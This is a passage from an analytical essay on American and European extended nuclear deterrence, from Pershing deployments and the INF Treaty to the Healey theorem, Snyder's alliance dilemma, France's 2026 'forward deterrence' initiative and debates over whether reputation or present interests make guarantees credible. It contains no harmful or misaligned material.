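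Whether the missiles coupled American and European security or decoupled them depended on how a president expected Moscow to respond. If firing a Pershing from Germany had a 90 percent chance of bringing retaliation against American cities, a president would be almost as reluctant to fire it as to launch a missile based in America. If the chance were only 10 percent, the president would be more willing to fire, but Europeans would probably suffer most of the retaliation. A missile could therefore make the threat more credible by making a war confined to Europe more plausible. Supporters could reasonably answer that Soviet leaders would not know how likely the president thought retaliation against American cities was, and might be unwilling to take the risk.

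Hundreds of thousands of people protested against the deployment in Bonn, London, Rome and other cities, and Schmidt's party turned against the missiles after he lost office in 1982. After West Germany's parliament approved them in November 1983, the first missiles arrived and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva. The allied governments had shown that they could carry out an unpopular decision under Soviet pressure, which may have impressed Moscow as much as the missiles did. But the protests also showed that many Europeans feared the weapons more than they feared decoupling.

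Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union gave up its own missiles of this kind. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted a broader version of that bargain, and he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Many Europeans were relieved, but some NATO officials and conservative politicians complained that removing the American missiles would decouple Europe from the United States again. Some Germans worried that in a war the remaining short-range weapons would explode mainly on German soil.

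### Did the guarantee keep the peace?

The Soviet Union never invaded a NATO member. The guarantee may have worked despite the doubts, because Soviet leaders could not rule out an American nuclear response. Or Moscow may not have wanted to invade Western Europe, in which case the guarantee was never tested.

The absence of an attack cannot decide between these readings. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three possibilities start out equally likely: the Soviets wanted to attack and the guarantee stopped them, they did not want to attack, or they wanted to attack and did not believe the guarantee. The first two would result in peace. If the third gives only a 20 percent chance of peace over four decades, then four decades without an attack lower its probability from 33 percent to about 9 percent and raise each of the others to about 45 percent. Peace is therefore good evidence against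 the third possibility, but it does not show whether the guarantee stopped an attack or the Soviets did not want to attack.

De Gaulle himself came to doubt the Soviet danger. He told President Nixon in 1969 that communism could "no longer conquer the world," according to a transcript quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014). He thought the Russians no longer believed they could conquer the West and were more concerned about a clash with China. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* records that on another occasion he described the threat of war as "visibly diminishing." The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, did plan to advance deep into Western Europe. A Czechoslovak plan from 1964 had troops reaching Lyon in about nine days. Because the plan assumed that NATO had attacked first, it is evidence of how the Pact meant to fight but not of any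 intention to start a war.

Berlin provides better evidence that the guarantee mattered. In 1958 and again in 1961, Nikita Khrushchev set a deadline for Western troops to leave West Berlin. Soviet forces could easily have blocked the roads to the city. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, recalled in *Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas Schoenbaum* (1986) that losing West Berlin would have been a devastating blow to NATO. Khrushchev let both deadlines pass. The Berlin Wall, which East Germany began building in August 1961, had by then stopped the flow of refugees, one of his main concerns, but the Western troops were still there. Fear of war is a likely reason he did not try to force them out, even if he never considered invading the rest of Western Europe.

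The Soviet Union used its army in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, countries the United States had not promised to defend. Its restraint farther west may mean that the American guarantee worked, or that the Soviet government was trying to keep the territory it already controlled. These explanations overlap, because a government's aims depend partly on the losses it expects from pursuing them.

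## Reassuring allies, and their fears of abandonment and entrapment

West European governments doubted the American guarantee for three decades, yet the Soviet Union never attacked a NATO member. One explanation is that allies need more convincing than enemies. Schelling wrote that a country has to persuade "enemies or allies" that it would fight abroad. To be deterred, Moscow only had to fear that an attack might bring war with the United States, but the allies had to trust the guarantee enough to stake their survival on it.

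Denis Healey, Britain's defense secretary from 1964 to 1970, wrote in his 1989 memoir, *The Time of My Life*, that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. He had already explained this "Healey theorem" in *Interview with Denis Healey, 1986* (1986), which WGBH recorded for a television history of the nuclear age. The figures are a rule of thumb from years of NATO meetings rather than measurements.

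### Why an ally needs more convincing than an attacker

The 5 percent matches the earlier calculation for an attacker with little to gain and a great deal to lose. An ally's calculation is different because it cannot be sure what kind of attacker it faces. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the hostile government is cautious and will be deterred by even a 6 percent chance that the protector will fight, and a 10 percent chance that it is reckless and will attack regardless. If the guarantee's credibility is 6 percent, the ally's chance of being attacked and then deserted is 10 percent × 94 percent, or 9.4 percent. If credibility is 95 percent, the chance is 0.5 percent. The extra credibility isn't needed to deter a cautious government, but it cuts the ally's risk of desertion by a factor of almost 19.

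Allies also have a reason to sound more worried than they are. A government that complains about the guarantee may get more troops or a new weapon, and it risks little by complaining. NATO's European members regularly asked for larger American forces than officials in Washington thought deterrence required. Bargaining may therefore explain some of Healey's 90-point gap between the credibility needed to deter the Soviet Union and the credibility needed to reassure Europeans.

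Allies may not be comforted even by a promise they believe. *Healey is Wrong* (Santoro and Glosserman, 2016) quotes a Japanese participant in a strategy discussion who was confident that Washington would retaliate for a North Korean attack, but added, "The problem is I won't care. I'll be dead." Santoro and Glosserman argued that Healey's rule was out of date, and that allies trusted the United States but feared that North Korea, China and Russia did not believe in American resolve. The claim that allies felt reassured became harder to defend less than a month after the article appeared, when Donald Trump, who had questioned during his campaign whether he would defend every NATO ally, won the presidency. Their objection that Healey's rule makes deterrence look easy holds up better, since deterrence may be hard when a rival cares more about the disputed territory than the protector does.

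### Deterrence and reassurance can conflict

The historian Michael Howard drew a sharper distinction in "Reassurance and Deterrence," in the winter 1982–83 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Arms Control Wonk's *Deterrence and Reassurance* (2009) quotes his definitions from a companion paper. Deterrence aims to persuade an adversary that it would lose far more by using force than it would gain, while reassurance aims to convince the public, at home and in allied countries, that fighting or preparing to fight would do more good than harm.

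Healey's scale implies that reassuring an ally takes more of what deters the enemy. Howard thought that more of it could make the ally feel worse. He doubted that the Pershing II missiles made West Europeans feel safer, though they might have made sense in nuclear strategists' calculations. Plans for limited nuclear war frightened people who lived where it would be fought.

Healey had seen the same thing from inside government. He told WGBH that he and McNamara could not get the European members of the Nuclear Planning Group to agree on any use of nuclear weapons, even nuclear land mines in the mountain passes between the Soviet Union and Turkey, where he thought an explosion would do no collateral damage. In another WGBH interview, he recalled that the Germans had nevertheless resisted moving away from massive retaliation. They wanted the Soviets to expect nuclear war but did not want to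 plan for one.

Howard's remedy was mostly political. *Deterrence & Reassurance* (Risso, 2022) describes Howard's view that Soviet leaders were cautious, worried men who already had trouble controlling their satellites. He wanted Western governments to stop exaggerating the threat and to show that Europe could be defended at a bearable cost, with Europeans taking more of the responsibility. This advice depends on his being right about the Soviets, because a government that calms its public about a neighbor that intends to attack makes that public less safe.

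At conferences in 2009, American officials and analysts wrongly cited Howard's essay to argue that the United States should keep its aging submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile, the Tomahawk, because it reassured Japan even if it added little to deterrence. Jeffrey Lewis, who founded Arms Control Wonk, objected that Howard had argued nearly the opposite. Lewis recommended sustained diplomacy and a better explanation of how conventional forces could defend Japan. The Obama administration decided to retire the missile in 2010 and began regular talks with Japan on extended deterrence. Japan stayed in the alliance and did not build a nuclear weapon, which suggests that consultation can sometimes replace a particular weapon.

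### Snyder's alliance dilemma

In "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that reassurance is hard to get right because every member of an alliance fears both abandonment and entrapment. Abandonment ranges from an ally changing sides to an ally failing to give support in a dispute. Entrapment means being dragged into a war over an ally's interests that one does not share, or shares only in part.

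Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that promises firm support makes its ally less likely to leave, but the ally may then take a harder line with its enemies and start a war that both must fight. A state that promises less is safer from such a war, but its ally may conclude that it can't count on support and look for another arrangement. Snyder expected the balance between the two fears to depend on how much each state needs the other, how precise their commitments are, and how far their interests overlap in the dispute. A highly dependent ally worries more about abandonment, while a protector with less at stake worries more about entrapment.

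Both fears arose in Korea in early 1968. On January 21, a team of 31 North Korean commandos sent to kill President Park Chung-hee came within a kilometer of his residence in Seoul. Two days later, North Korea seized the *Pueblo*. Park wanted to retaliate for the raid, but the United States already had half a million troops in Vietnam and did not want a second Asian war. When it began talking directly to North Korea about the ship's 82 captured sailors, it seemed to Park to care more about them than about the attempt on his life.

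Park might have struck the North if President Johnson had promised to back whatever South Korea did, or if Johnson had simply told him to do nothing. In the second case, he might instead have brought home some of the roughly 50,000 South Korean soldiers fighting alongside the Americans in Vietnam. Johnson sent an envoy, Cyrus Vance, who urged restraint and offered $100 million in extra military aid, and the two governments began annual meetings of their defense ministers. An American general also had operational control of most of the South Korean army, which made it harder for Park to start a war alone, and he did not retaliate.

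The settlement did not last. In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 troops, partly because he wanted Asian allies to do more of their own fighting. The withdrawal was meant to reduce American exposure, but it increased South Korea's fear of abandonment so much that Park risked the alliance by starting a secret nuclear weapons program. American pressure and promises to keep forces in the country persuaded him to give it up, and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975.

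### South Korea and the Washington Declaration

North Korea can now threaten American cities with long-range missiles, so South Koreans have the same reason de Gaulle had to doubt the American guarantee. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol said publicly that if the North Korean threat worsened, his country might ask for American nuclear weapons on its soil or build its own.

Washington answered in April with the Washington Declaration, a joint statement in which the United States promised to "make every effort to consult" South Korea about any use of nuclear weapons on the peninsula. It also promised a swift and overwhelming response to any North Korean nuclear attack and more visible deployments, including a visit by a submarine armed with nuclear missiles. In return, Yoon declared full confidence in the American commitment and reaffirmed that South Korea would stay within the Non-Proliferation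 Treaty. The declaration also created a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which officials from both countries discuss nuclear planning and how South Korean conventional forces would support American nuclear operations. The group held its first meeting in Seoul on July 18, the day the submarine USS *Kentucky* arrived in Busan.

Like NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, the arrangement lets the ally express its views but gives it no control. Snyder's theory helps explain this design. Consultation can ease South Korea's fears of being abandoned and of Washington starting a nuclear war without asking it, while the United States avoids an automatic commitment.

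The declaration did not obviously reassure the public. The Chey Institute, a South Korean foundation, commissioned polls before and after it. The share of South Koreans who thought the United States would use its nuclear deterrent for them in an emergency fell from 51 percent in late 2022 to 39 percent about a year later, while the share who thought their country needed its own bomb fell from 77 percent to 73 percent. If doubt about America were the main reason for wanting a bomb, the second figure should have risen. The four-point drop could be due to chance, but the polls give no sign that support for a bomb rises with doubt about America.

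In a survey experiment in South Korea, the political scientist Lauren Sukin found that making the American nuclear commitment look more credible could increase support for an independent bomb ("Credible Nuclear Security Commitments Can Backfire," 2020). South Koreans who believe Washington would use nuclear weapons may fear that it would do so too readily, in a war that would hurt them most. A national arsenal would give South Korea a way to deter the North without leaving that decision to a foreign president. In Snyder's terms, these respondents feared entrapment more than abandonment.

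Sukin's finding is a serious problem for the idea that a protector should make its promise as believable as possible. But her results come from people answering questions about a hypothetical policy, and the threats that Trump and Kim Jong Un exchanged in 2017 may have made a credible American threat sound reckless. Her experiment also shows only that some people react this way. Others may want nuclear weapons because they expect their protector to abandon them or because they think a major country should have them.

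The polls are good evidence of public unease, but they are a poor guide to what a government will do. Public support for a South Korean bomb has stayed high for years, yet the country has not built one. In polls by the Asan Institute, another South Korean research organization, support was about 70 percent in 2022, 71 percent in 2024 and 76 percent in 2025. It drops when interviewers mention sanctions or damage to the alliance. Support is also much lower among foreign policy specialists, whose work involves weighing those consequences. Only 34 percent of them favored a bomb in a survey that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published in 2024. President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, has said that South Korea will keep to the treaty.

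### American statements on NATO in 2025 and 2026

In Europe the fear of abandonment grew quickly after Trump returned to office. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told European governments that the United States could no longer focus mainly on their security. The next month Trump said of allies that spend too little, "If they don't pay, I'm not going to defend them." In June, on his way to a NATO summit in The Hague, he said the alliance's mutual defense clause could be defined in different ways. The next day he and the other leaders approved a declaration that described their commitment to collective defense as "ironclad," and the allies agreed to spend 5 percent of their national income on defense and related needs by 2035.

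Trump's demands for Greenland, which belongs to a NATO ally, added to the doubts. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 gave Europeans the main responsibility for their own conventional defense, with more limited American support. None of these texts withdrew the nuclear guarantee. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in May 2026 that it remained unchanged, according to EconoTimes' *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (2026). But cutting American troops could still make the guarantee less credible if an attacker judges it partly by their presence. The foreword to Echevarria's *Weaponizing Risk* (2025), from the US Army War College, said that a smaller American presence in Europe was likely and that NATO would need new ways to keep its threats credible.

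Some American arguments for doing less for allies stem from the fear of entrapment. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence, Extended Deterrence, Arms Control and Allies* (2026) observes that many people now consider the costs and risks of the traditional alliance commitments unacceptable, especially when most allies have relied too heavily on American power. Defense Priorities wants the United States to leave "unnecessary commitments to extended deterrence," because its main allies could defend themselves, with their own nuclear weapons if necessary. Leaving would lower the risk to American cities, but it would also confirm the allies' fear of abandonment and give some of them a reason to build nuclear weapons, which could endanger Americans too.

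### What Britain and France have offered

As a first step, Prime Minister Keir Starmer and President Macron said in the Northwood Declaration of July 10, 2025, that Britain and France would keep their nuclear forces independent but could coordinate them. They declared that there was "no extreme threat to Europe that would not prompt a response" by both countries, and they set up a joint steering group for nuclear policy, capabilities and operations. The declaration does not define an extreme threat or specify whether the response would be nuclear.

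Macron went further on March 2, 2026, in a speech at the submarine base at Île Longue in Brittany. Under what he called "forward deterrence," France could temporarily send nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft to partner countries, and partners could join French nuclear exercises and help with early warning, air defense and long-range conventional strikes. The eight partners he named were Belgium, Britain, Denmark, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Norway became the ninth in May, and Finland the tenth in September. Macron also said France would enlarge its arsenal of about 290 warheads and stop publishing the total.

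EconoTimes reports that he ruled out a formal guarantee or any sharing of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the partners have gained a closer relationship with France but no promise they can hold it to. According to Finland's government, taking part does not oblige countries to defend one another in the way NATO membership does, and France has not asked them to help pay for its arsenal. These terms protect France from entrapment, because its partners have no treaty right to demand that it fight and cannot claim a say by pointing to money they have contributed.

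The partners have been careful too. Finland and Norway will not host nuclear weapons in peacetime. Italy declined to join the French project, and the three Baltic states, the most exposed to Russia, are outside it, according to Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. In October 2026 the head of the Royal Navy said that Britain's deterrent would extend to the Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of northern countries that includes the Baltic states. Britain already assigns its nuclear weapons to NATO's defense, so the remark may have emphasized an existing commitment more than it added protection.

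### German and Polish responses

Germany has gone furthest in practice. It formed a nuclear steering group with France in March, and in July a Rafale visited the German air base at Nörvenich, the first French nuclear-capable jet Germany had hosted (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe*). Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise. He stressed that the plan "complements" NATO's nuclear sharing, under which German aircraft would deliver American bombs if the American president authorized it.

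Merz's caution reflects Snyder's dilemma. European governments that prepare for American abandonment may encourage it, because a president who wants to do less can point to the French alternative. The Franco-German declaration therefore says that cooperation will reinforce NATO's nuclear arrangements, not replace them. Höller (2026) reports in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* that comments by a senior Pentagon official seemed to give the initiative tacit backing. Europeans could take that as approval from an ally that wants a stronger Europe, or as a sign that Washington would be glad to hand over the job of protecting them.

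Poland has looked for protection from several sources. In March 2025 Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should consider opportunities related to nuclear weapons, and President Andrzej Duda asked the United States to station some there. In May Poland signed a treaty with France that promises mutual assistance, and in 2026 it joined Macron's initiative. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, said in February 2026 that he favored developing a Polish nuclear capability. Poland has not started a weapons program, and its leaders still treat the American alliance as essential, but their pursuit of a French guarantee and discussion of a Polish capability suggest that they are not fully confident in American protection.

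### Could a European guarantee work?

French officials argue that their threat could be more credible than America's because the fate of France's neighbors matters more to France than to the United States. De Gaulle made the same point when he compared the Rhine with the Atlantic. Their argument implies a higher V in the earlier condition for when a protector will fight. But a nuclear war could destroy France more completely than the United States, which raises D. France also has a far smaller arsenal than Russia with which to limit the damage.

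Ford, a former American official, doubts that the French plan can guarantee the security of the whole alliance. Macron said that France's vital interests do not stop at its borders, but he did not commit France to defending others, and Ford asks why anyone should believe that the French would risk Paris for Tallinn or Warsaw. Macron also rejected flexible nuclear response and described French weapons as exclusively strategic. Ford concludes that France lacks the means to manage escalation in steps, which would leave a French president with much the same choice between surrender and suicide that critics saw in Dulles's massive retaliation. He also cites the analyst Frank Kuhn, who argues that sending Rafales abroad is probably meant to protect them from missile attacks on French bases.

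The objection about escalation is somewhat overstated, since French doctrine has long allowed for a single nuclear warning shot before a larger strike. Dispersal could also help allies, even if France does it for its own sake, because the aircraft would be harder to destroy. If Healey was right, French weapons need to create only a modest doubt to deter Moscow, but would have much more trouble reassuring Warsaw.

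Ford proposes that Europeans develop their own extended deterrent, either to strengthen NATO or to prepare for an American departure. He thinks it could be considerably easier, quicker and cheaper than people expect, though still difficult and expensive. By his own standards, such a force would need weapons suited to limited use and a government visibly committed to using them to defend other countries. Europeans could buy the weapons, but agreeing on who would decide to fire them is harder, as they found with the Multilateral Force. Planning for limited use on European soil would also bring back the fears Howard described.

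For now, the French initiative depends on the American nuclear guarantee, whose loss it might one day have to compensate for. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) considers the initiative valuable but says its success depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. In *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, Stokes (2026) warns that without careful coordination the initiative could produce conflicting signals, disputes over bases and new anxiety about the American guarantee.

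*Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz, 2026) stresses that French politics could also end the plan. France elects a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot run again. Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally said in 2025 that France should not share its deterrent. A successor could stop the visits and exercises without breaking any formal guarantee, because Macron has not given the partners one.

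## Past conduct or present interests in judging a promise

France has promised to defend Poland before. Germany invaded in September 1939 and France declared war two days later, but the French army barely advanced, and Poland fell in about five weeks. A Polish official weighing Macron's offer in 2026 could treat this as a reason to doubt French promises, or could set 1939 aside and ask what France could do to Russia now and how much France would lose if Poland fell.

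In political science, reputation theory holds that observers infer a state's resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses rather than back down, from its past behavior. Current-calculus theory holds that observers judge a threat or promise by whether the state has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to do so.

The theories disagree about what follows a retreat. Suppose a protector abandons a poor country where it has few interests, while an attacker is considering an invasion of one of the protector's treaty allies. Before the retreat, the attacker estimated an 8 percent chance that the protector would fight for the ally, and a 5 percent chance is enough to deter it. If reputation theory is right, the attacker will lower its estimate, perhaps to 4 percent, and the guarantee will no longer deter it. If current-calculus theory is right, the estimate will stay at 8 percent, because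 the ally is worth as much to the protector as before. The estimate may rise if the protector moves the withdrawn troops to the ally's border.

### Schelling's case for saving face

Schelling's commitment devices depend partly on a state's reputation, and he gave the best-known argument for fighting to protect that reputation. He wrote in *Arms and Influence* that few places are worth a serious war by themselves, but that defending one of them may preserve a country's commitments elsewhere. He thought that the United States had lost 30,000 dead in Korea "to save face," and that it was worth it. By face he meant other countries' expectations of how the United States would behave. President Truman had made a similar case in 1950, saying that failing to respond in Korea would be "an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere."

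The argument that a state must fight to protect its reputation can justify a war almost anywhere. In March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that 70 percent of the American aim in Vietnam was to avoid a humiliating defeat that would damage the country's reputation as a guarantor. If adversaries do not judge the United States by its past conduct, much of the war served no purpose.

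### Press on the 1930s, Berlin and Cuba

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press tested whether leaders judge their opponents by past conduct. He relied on records of private deliberations, because leaders often talk about credibility in public to win support for a policy.

Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, argues that German leaders in the 1930s, his earliest cases, judged British and French threats by military strength. In his account, they took the threats seriously while the Allies were stronger and stopped doing so once Germany had the advantage. Britain and France had let Germany send troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annex Austria in March 1938, and that September they agreed at Munich to give it part of Czechoslovakia. Reputation theory implies that these concessions would have led German leaders to take each new threat less seriously.

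Hitler's speech to his commanders on August 22, 1939, ten days before the invasion of Poland, mostly supports Press. In the version published by German History in Documents and Images, Hitler says that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent and had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, and that neither Britain nor France could fulfill its obligations. But he also cites past conduct, saying "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich," and reminding the generals that his earlier gambles paid off.

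The case cannot settle the matter, because Munich also changed the military balance. Germany gained the Czech border fortifications, and in March 1939 it seized the rest of the Czech lands and a large stock of weapons. A German general who felt more confident that summer might have been responding to Germany's greater strength or to the concessions Britain and France had made at Munich. Hitler was also wrong to be confident, since Britain and France did declare war.

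Berlin is a better test because the theories predict opposite results. From 1958 Khrushchev repeatedly made threats over the city and then let them lapse, while Soviet nuclear forces grew. His credibility should have fallen if his opponents judged him by his record, and risen if they judged him by his power. In *What causes credibility?*, the 2001 thesis behind the book, Press concludes from American and British archives that it rose between 1958 and 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers feared that Khrushchev would move against West Berlin if they attacked Cuba, although he had backed down over Berlin before.

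The same officials constantly worried that Moscow would judge them by their record, though they did not judge Moscow that way. Press concludes that countries should not fight to build a reputation for keeping their word, because others will believe a threat backed by enough power and a substantial interest.

### Mercer on allies and adversaries

Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) offers another explanation for what happened over Berlin. Mercer drew on psychological research suggesting that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstances. When an adversary stands firm, its opponents dislike this and decide that the adversary is resolute. If it backs down, they are relieved but assume that it had little choice, and do not count on it doing so again. An ally that backs down, by contrast, seems unreliable by nature,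 while one that stands firm gets little credit. Mercer tested the argument on crises over Morocco and Bosnia in the decade before the First World War.

If Mercer is right, a protector that deserts one ally will alarm the others without much encouraging its enemies. This would help explain why Healey thought Europeans were much harder to convince than Russians. It would also mean that a protector gains little trust from its allies by keeping its promises.

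### The reply from dispute data

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), object that Press looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. By the time a crisis begins, past conduct has already shaped what each government believes about the other's interests. Ministers then discuss new information, such as troop movements, and may say that the enemy cares deeply about the territory without mentioning the incident that led them to think so.

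Before invading the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina's junta judged Britain's interests by its past conduct, and misjudged them. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain had settled colonial disputes by negotiation ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia. The junta concluded that Britain would not fight for the islands, but Britain fought and won. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find Argentine officials insisting that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but would not learn why they believed it.

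Past conduct may also influence which crises happen, because a state that others consider resolute will face fewer challenges. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked for this effect in a dataset of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other in a given year. A country that yielded in a dispute without using force got a bad-reputation score of 1 the following year, and the score then fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

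A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. This estimate accounts for the number of disputes the country had recently been in, relative power, distance and alliances. The increase was smaller, about 60 percent, for challenges from countries that had only watched the original dispute. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller and statistically uncertain effect on territorial challenges. A country that had yielded was still more likely to be challenged after its leader changed.

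These effects are large, but most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years, so even a doubled risk is small. The data can't fully separate a reputation for weakness from weakness itself. A government that yields because its public is tired of war may face another challenge for the same reason, and the study's measure of national power would not capture that fatigue. The study also counts challenges to the country that yielded, not to its allies, so it is only indirect evidence about nuclear guarantees.

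Research on alliances provides more direct evidence. In War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite findings that governments seek out partners that have kept their alliance commitments and offer them better terms. A critic in the same magazine accepts that America's record probably influences potential adversaries, but denies that the United States must intervene in one country to coerce another. The critic's view is close to the data, which show the strongest effects when the old and new disputes are alike.

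### Whether allies want loyalty everywhere

Schelling's argument depends on allies being glad to see their protector fight for someone else. Iain Henry's *What Allies Want* (2020) challenges this with the crisis of 1954–55, when China shelled small coastal islands held by Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. Several American allies did not want Washington to fight for the islands because they feared a wider war with China. Henry argues that allies want a protector whose interests match their own, so that it will neither desert them nor drag them into a war they don't want. They may therefore welcome a retreat if they think the protector is fighting in the wrong place.

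The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Jennifer Spindel came to a similar view from official statements, private conversations and declassified documents of the Vietnam era. Writing for the site Good Authority, they report that the war made allies outside the region more nervous, because the United States was using up resources and public patience that it might need to defend them. The long war, not its chaotic end, damaged relations with important European allies. Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021) reports that not all Soviet officials believed the defeat had shattered American credibility or that the United States would no longer defend its core interests.

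### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul on August 15, 2021, after America had failed to keep a friendly government in power, many people predicted that American promises would lose their value. The next day, an editorial in the Global Times, a Chinese state-affiliated newspaper, suggested that Taiwan was likely to be "abandoned" (King's College London, *Afghanistan withdrawal has Taiwan pondering its alliance with the US*). The newspaper had reason to write this whether or not Chinese leaders believed it. Even some Conservatives in the British parliament argued that Britain should depend less on the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

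Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, compared survey answers from 17,258 people in 24 countries in the 30 days before and after Kabul fell. Approval of American leadership dropped by 4.7 percentage points in their preferred estimate, while approval of Russia and China did not rise. The drop was smaller than the 12-point rise when Joe Biden succeeded Trump that January. People can also disapprove of how a president handled an evacuation and still expect him to defend an ally. The sample included only three NATO members, Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey, and neither Japan nor South Korea.

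Kim, Byun and Ko, whom Myrick and Marble cite, studied guarantees more directly in survey experiments. Americans tended to think that the withdrawal from Afghanistan would hurt their country's credibility in East Asia, but reminding South Koreans and Chinese of it did not reduce their confidence that the United States would keep its commitments there. Confidence rose when respondents also read that the withdrawal could free American forces for their region. These results fit current-calculus theory and Henry's argument better than reputation theory. They also resemble Press's finding in the Berlin records that Americans worried about their own reputation but did not judge others by theirs. However, the respondents were members of the public, and generals and ministers may reason differently.

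Specialists who followed allied governments also gave more weight to present conditions. Proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) attribute Asian allies' doubts mainly to the worsening regional military balance and America's growing vulnerability to North Korean and Chinese nuclear weapons, rather than to Afghanistan. A year after the withdrawal, an analyst in Berlin said Germans feared that American electoral politics would weaken the commitment to Europe (KUNC, *How U.S. allies view the country a year after its withdrawal*, 2022). Current policy also seems to have contributed to later declines in South Korean and Taiwanese confidence. Brookings' *The Trump effect on public attitudes toward America* links them partly to Trump, who had threatened to remove American troops from South Korea.

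Much less is known about how adversaries viewed the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Russia invaded Ukraine six months after Kabul fell, and some experts have asked whether the withdrawal made the United States look weak. Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, but the withdrawal could still have influenced the final decision to invade. Historians cannot yet read the Russian and Chinese records that might show what each government concluded from it.

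Afghanistan is also a weak test of reputation theory, because few people thought the United States had as much at stake there as in Germany or Japan. The collapse may still have changed how others see American power. An article in War on the Rocks argues that past operations can influence what observers expect of a military later. A Chinese planner could decide that the United States is bad at building allied armies without deciding that it breaks its promises.

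### A good record when power declines

The two theories have different implications for a protector that falls behind in AI, but the earlier condition for when a protector will fight shows how they could both be partly right. The protector would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war. Suppose the attacker does not know whether the protector values its ally at 60 points or 20. The protector will accept up to a 6 percent risk of nuclear war to defend an ally it values at 60, and up to 2 percent for one it values at 20.

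While the forces are evenly matched, defending the ally carries a 1.5 percent risk. The protector would fight whether it places a high or low value on the ally, so its record makes no difference. If the attacker then gains an AI lead, it can overrun the ally's defenses faster, which forces the protector to rely more on nuclear threats and raises the risk to 4 percent. At that level, only a protector that values the ally at 60 would fight, and the guarantee deters only if the attacker sees at least a 5 percent chance of facing such a protector. The guarantee still holds if a good record has persuaded the attacker that the chance is 30 percent, but not if a poor record has cut it to 3 percent. If the lead grows until the risk reaches 8 percent, neither type of protector would fight, and even a perfect record would not help.

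In this example, a good record slows the loss of credibility but can't prevent it. If Press is right that observers judge interests only by present facts, a good record doesn't slow the loss at all. The guarantee would weaken as soon as others saw the protector fall behind, possibly before the AI leader had fielded any new weapons. If Mercer is right, allies would lose faith sooner than adversaries would, because allies never gave the protector much credit for its record.

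A protector in this position might fight over something minor to show that it is still resolute. Press's findings suggest this would achieve nothing. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest it could help if the dispute closely resembled the one the protector hoped to deter, such as a threat to another ally's territory. A long war somewhere less important would probably make the protector's allies more anxious, as Vietnam did, and would use up forces it could no longer easily spare.

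## Conceded spheres of influence in Hungary and Czechoslovakia

The United States had never promised to defend Hungary or Czechoslovakia, so it broke no guarantee when the Soviet army crushed Hungary's revolution in 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968. Both countries belonged to the Warsaw Pact and were in a tacitly conceded sphere of influence, a region where one great power can use force without expecting its rival to fight, although the rival has never accepted its right to do so. Washington condemned both invasions and never recognized Soviet control of Eastern Europe as legitimate, but Soviet leaders had good reason to think the United States would not go to war over the region.

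### Hungary, October and November 1956

The Eisenhower administration came to office talking about liberating Eastern Europe. According to *This Day In History*, Dulles told a Senate hearing in January 1953 that the world would never have a secure peace while Soviet communism dominated a third of its people. By the summer of 1956 the policy was more modest. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, a declassified study by the historian Ronald Landa, describes a secret policy of encouraging communist governments with some independence from Moscow, like Yugoslavia's. Officials made no plans for a national revolution because they thought one was impossible.

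Dulles publicly ruled out military intervention before the Hungarian uprising began. On October 21, two days after Poland's new leader, Wladyslaw Gomulka, stood up to Khrushchev in Warsaw, a television interviewer asked Dulles what the United States would do if Moscow used force there. Dulles said he did not think the United States would send troops to Poland or East Germany. He said doing so would start a world war, in which the people it was meant to help would probably be wiped out.

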